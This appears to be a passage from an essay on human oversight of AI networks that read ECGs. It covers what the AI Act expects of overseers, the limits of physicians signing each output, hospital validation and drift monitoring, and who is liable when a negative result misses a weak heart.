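Suppose a hospital assigns a physician to oversee a network that estimates a patient's age from an ECG, and the network estimates that a 57-year-old man is 64.

| What Article 14 expects the overseer to be able to do | What she could do about the ECG age |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions | Reject a faulty recording, and notice if the network starts guessing calendar age differently |
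| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that people may accept the number too easily, without knowing how much weight it deserves |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explain that the network estimated his calendar age and was seven years off |
| Disregard or override the output | Leave the 64 out of his record, with no more reason than for any other patient |
| Stop the system | Switch it off |

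A physician could monitor a network that estimates age from ECGs because the hospital knows every patient's birth date. If the gaps between ECG age and calendar age have a standard deviation of 8.6 years, which fits the Mayo network's average error, the average gap normally varies by less than a year between groups of 100 patients. A three-year shift after the hospital buys new ECG machines would therefore stand out within 100 patients, but it would show only that the network's estimates had changed. The physician would have to compare patients of similar ages, because the typical gap depends on age.

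The physician would accomplish little by overriding individual ECG ages, because no finding could show her that this man's heart is not 64. If she rejected only the ages that surprised her, she would keep those that matched her impression and learn nothing new from the network. The useful decision is whether to show ECG ages to anyone, and she would need her hospital's agreement to make it.

### A physician signs each output

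Physicians are expected to compare a rule-based ECG statement with the tracing before signing it. One of the physicians in Stockholm wanted the same for AI outputs and accepted that whoever signs is responsible if the diagnosis is wrong. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, recommends something similar for software that classifies bone marrow cells. A clinician would explicitly confirm each AI recommendation before it entered the patient's record, using an interface that made it easy to disagree.

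A signature gives the patient a named person to ask about the result and makes someone who knows the patient think about the output. The physician of the breathless man with swollen ankles might have ordered his echocardiogram if she had needed to record why she accepted a negative result. She could have recorded her reasons without seeing his ejection fraction on the tracing.

A pathologist who doubts an AI's label can look at the cell again, but a physician cannot check a prediction of low ejection fraction on the ECG tracing. For 10,000 patients, 8% of whom have a low ejection fraction, the Mayo network would give about 8,000 negative outputs at its 2019 accuracy, and about 110 of them would be wrong. Physicians who spent ten seconds signing each negative output would need about 22 hours. They could not confidently identify any of the 110 errors from the tracings, though they might catch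 a few from the patients' histories.

If the signing physician is liable for every missed case, she has a reason to order echocardiograms even after negative outputs. Among patients with negative outputs, physicians would need about 73 echocardiograms to find each missed case, and if they scanned everyone, the network would serve no purpose. Allgårdh and colleagues warn that physicians may become formally responsible for information that is hard to verify, explain or act on.

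A physician could honestly sign a narrower statement, that she has seen the result and considered it with the patient's history. The comparison with laboratory results does not support making her responsible for the output's accuracy. When a faulty analyser reports a wrong potassium level, people would normally hold the laboratory responsible for the error and the physician responsible only for how she used the result.

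### The institution answers for the system

A hospital could take responsibility for an ECG network as a laboratory does for its assays. Under FDA rules, neither an ECG network nor software that converts an assay's signal into a potassium level is exempt from device regulation as decision-support software, because both analyze signals.

The hospital would first validate the network on its own past ECGs, each paired with an echocardiogram done soon after. To measure sensitivity to within about seven percentage points, it would need about 100 patients with a low ejection fraction, which means 1,250 pairs if 8% of patients have one. The Boston researchers validated EchoNext-Mini this way on a much larger scale.

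Quality control would cover the recordings and the machines. In the study of Anumana's device, a single filter setting accounted for most of the rejected recordings. A technician who reviews all the outputs could find such a setting, while a physician who signs them one at a time would see scattered error messages.

The hospital can also monitor the share of ECGs that the network flags, without waiting for any scans. If the network usually flags 20% of 1,000 ECGs a week, weekly alerts would mostly stay between 175 and 225. A week with 260 would suggest a change, perhaps in the machines or the mix of patients. But the total could stay the same if a fault made the network both miss more weak hearts and raise more false alarms.

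Performing echocardiograms on a random sample of patients with negative outputs would measure misses only roughly. If 1.4% of these patients have a low ejection fraction, 500 scans would find about seven cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 2.9%. A sample of that size could reveal a very large increase in misses but might not reveal a doubling. This is the main practical objection to the comparison with a laboratory.

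Finally, the hospital would define what happens after a positive output. To avoid follow-up gaps like those in EAGLE, it could book the scan automatically unless a physician cancelled it and gave a reason. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that ECG networks work best as decision support under a clinician's supervision, with explicit follow-up tests and care pathways.

Allgårdh and colleagues want these rules to also cover which unexpected findings patients hear about, who tells them, and whether patients can decline some kinds of prediction. One participant compared the predictions to testing for BRCA1 and BRCA2, genes in which mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. People who take that test usually know beforehand that it predicts risk, but a patient who had an ECG for chest pain may never have agreed to a prediction about his future health. A hospital could decide not to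 report ECG ages at all, both for this reason and because no follow-up test exists for them.

Institutional responsibility has disadvantages too. A small practice may have no one to run a validation programme and too few patients to measure the network's accuracy. A hospital that pays for echocardiograms has a financial reason to choose a cutoff that produces fewer alerts. Physicians who know that the hospital has validated the network may also examine individual patients less carefully. Validation can't replace their judgement, because the hospital's committee doesn't know about an individual patient's signs, such as swollen ankles.

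It makes most sense to divide responsibility by what each party can find out. The hospital should answer for how accurate the network is among its patients, and the physician for whether an output fits the patient in front of her.

### A missed diagnosis after a negative output

Gitau calls accountability for harm from AI-assisted diagnosis philosophically and legally unresolved. He points out that the AI Act requires monitoring and traceability but does not settle how clinicians, developers and institutions share responsibility. Under ordinary negligence rules, a patient generally has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The table applies this test to four patients who had a weak heart but a negative AI result. Courts in different countries could decide these cases differently.

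| What happened | Who would most plausibly be liable |
|---|---|
| The patient was breathless with swollen ankles, and the physician cancelled a scan because of the output | The physician, because the symptoms justified the scan anyway |
| The patient had no symptoms, and the network was as accurate as expected | Probably nobody |
| The hospital changed a filter on its ECG machines, and misses rose for months without anyone checking | The hospital |
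| The manufacturer knew that the network missed more cases in young people and left this out of the instructions | The manufacturer |

If the physician who signed the output were responsible for its correctness, she would be liable in all four cases, although she could have prevented the harm only in the first. Patients would know whom to sue, but hospitals and manufacturers would be under less pressure to find faults that only they can detect.

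In the first case, the warning that FDA-cleared devices carry about negative results strengthens the claim against the physician, who ignored both the warning and the patient's symptoms. The warning gives her little guidance when a patient has no symptoms, since she cannot reasonably scan everyone with a negative output.

The patient would have trouble proving the third and fourth cases. Even a network that works as designed misses some weak hearts, so one missed diagnosis is little evidence of a fault. If the network's sensitivity had fallen from 86% to 60%, only someone with the pooled results could see the drop. Monitoring the network creates records that a patient's lawyer could use against the hospital, so hospitals have an incentive not to monitor. Courts or regulators could remove this incentive by treating the absence of monitoring as a failure of care in itself.
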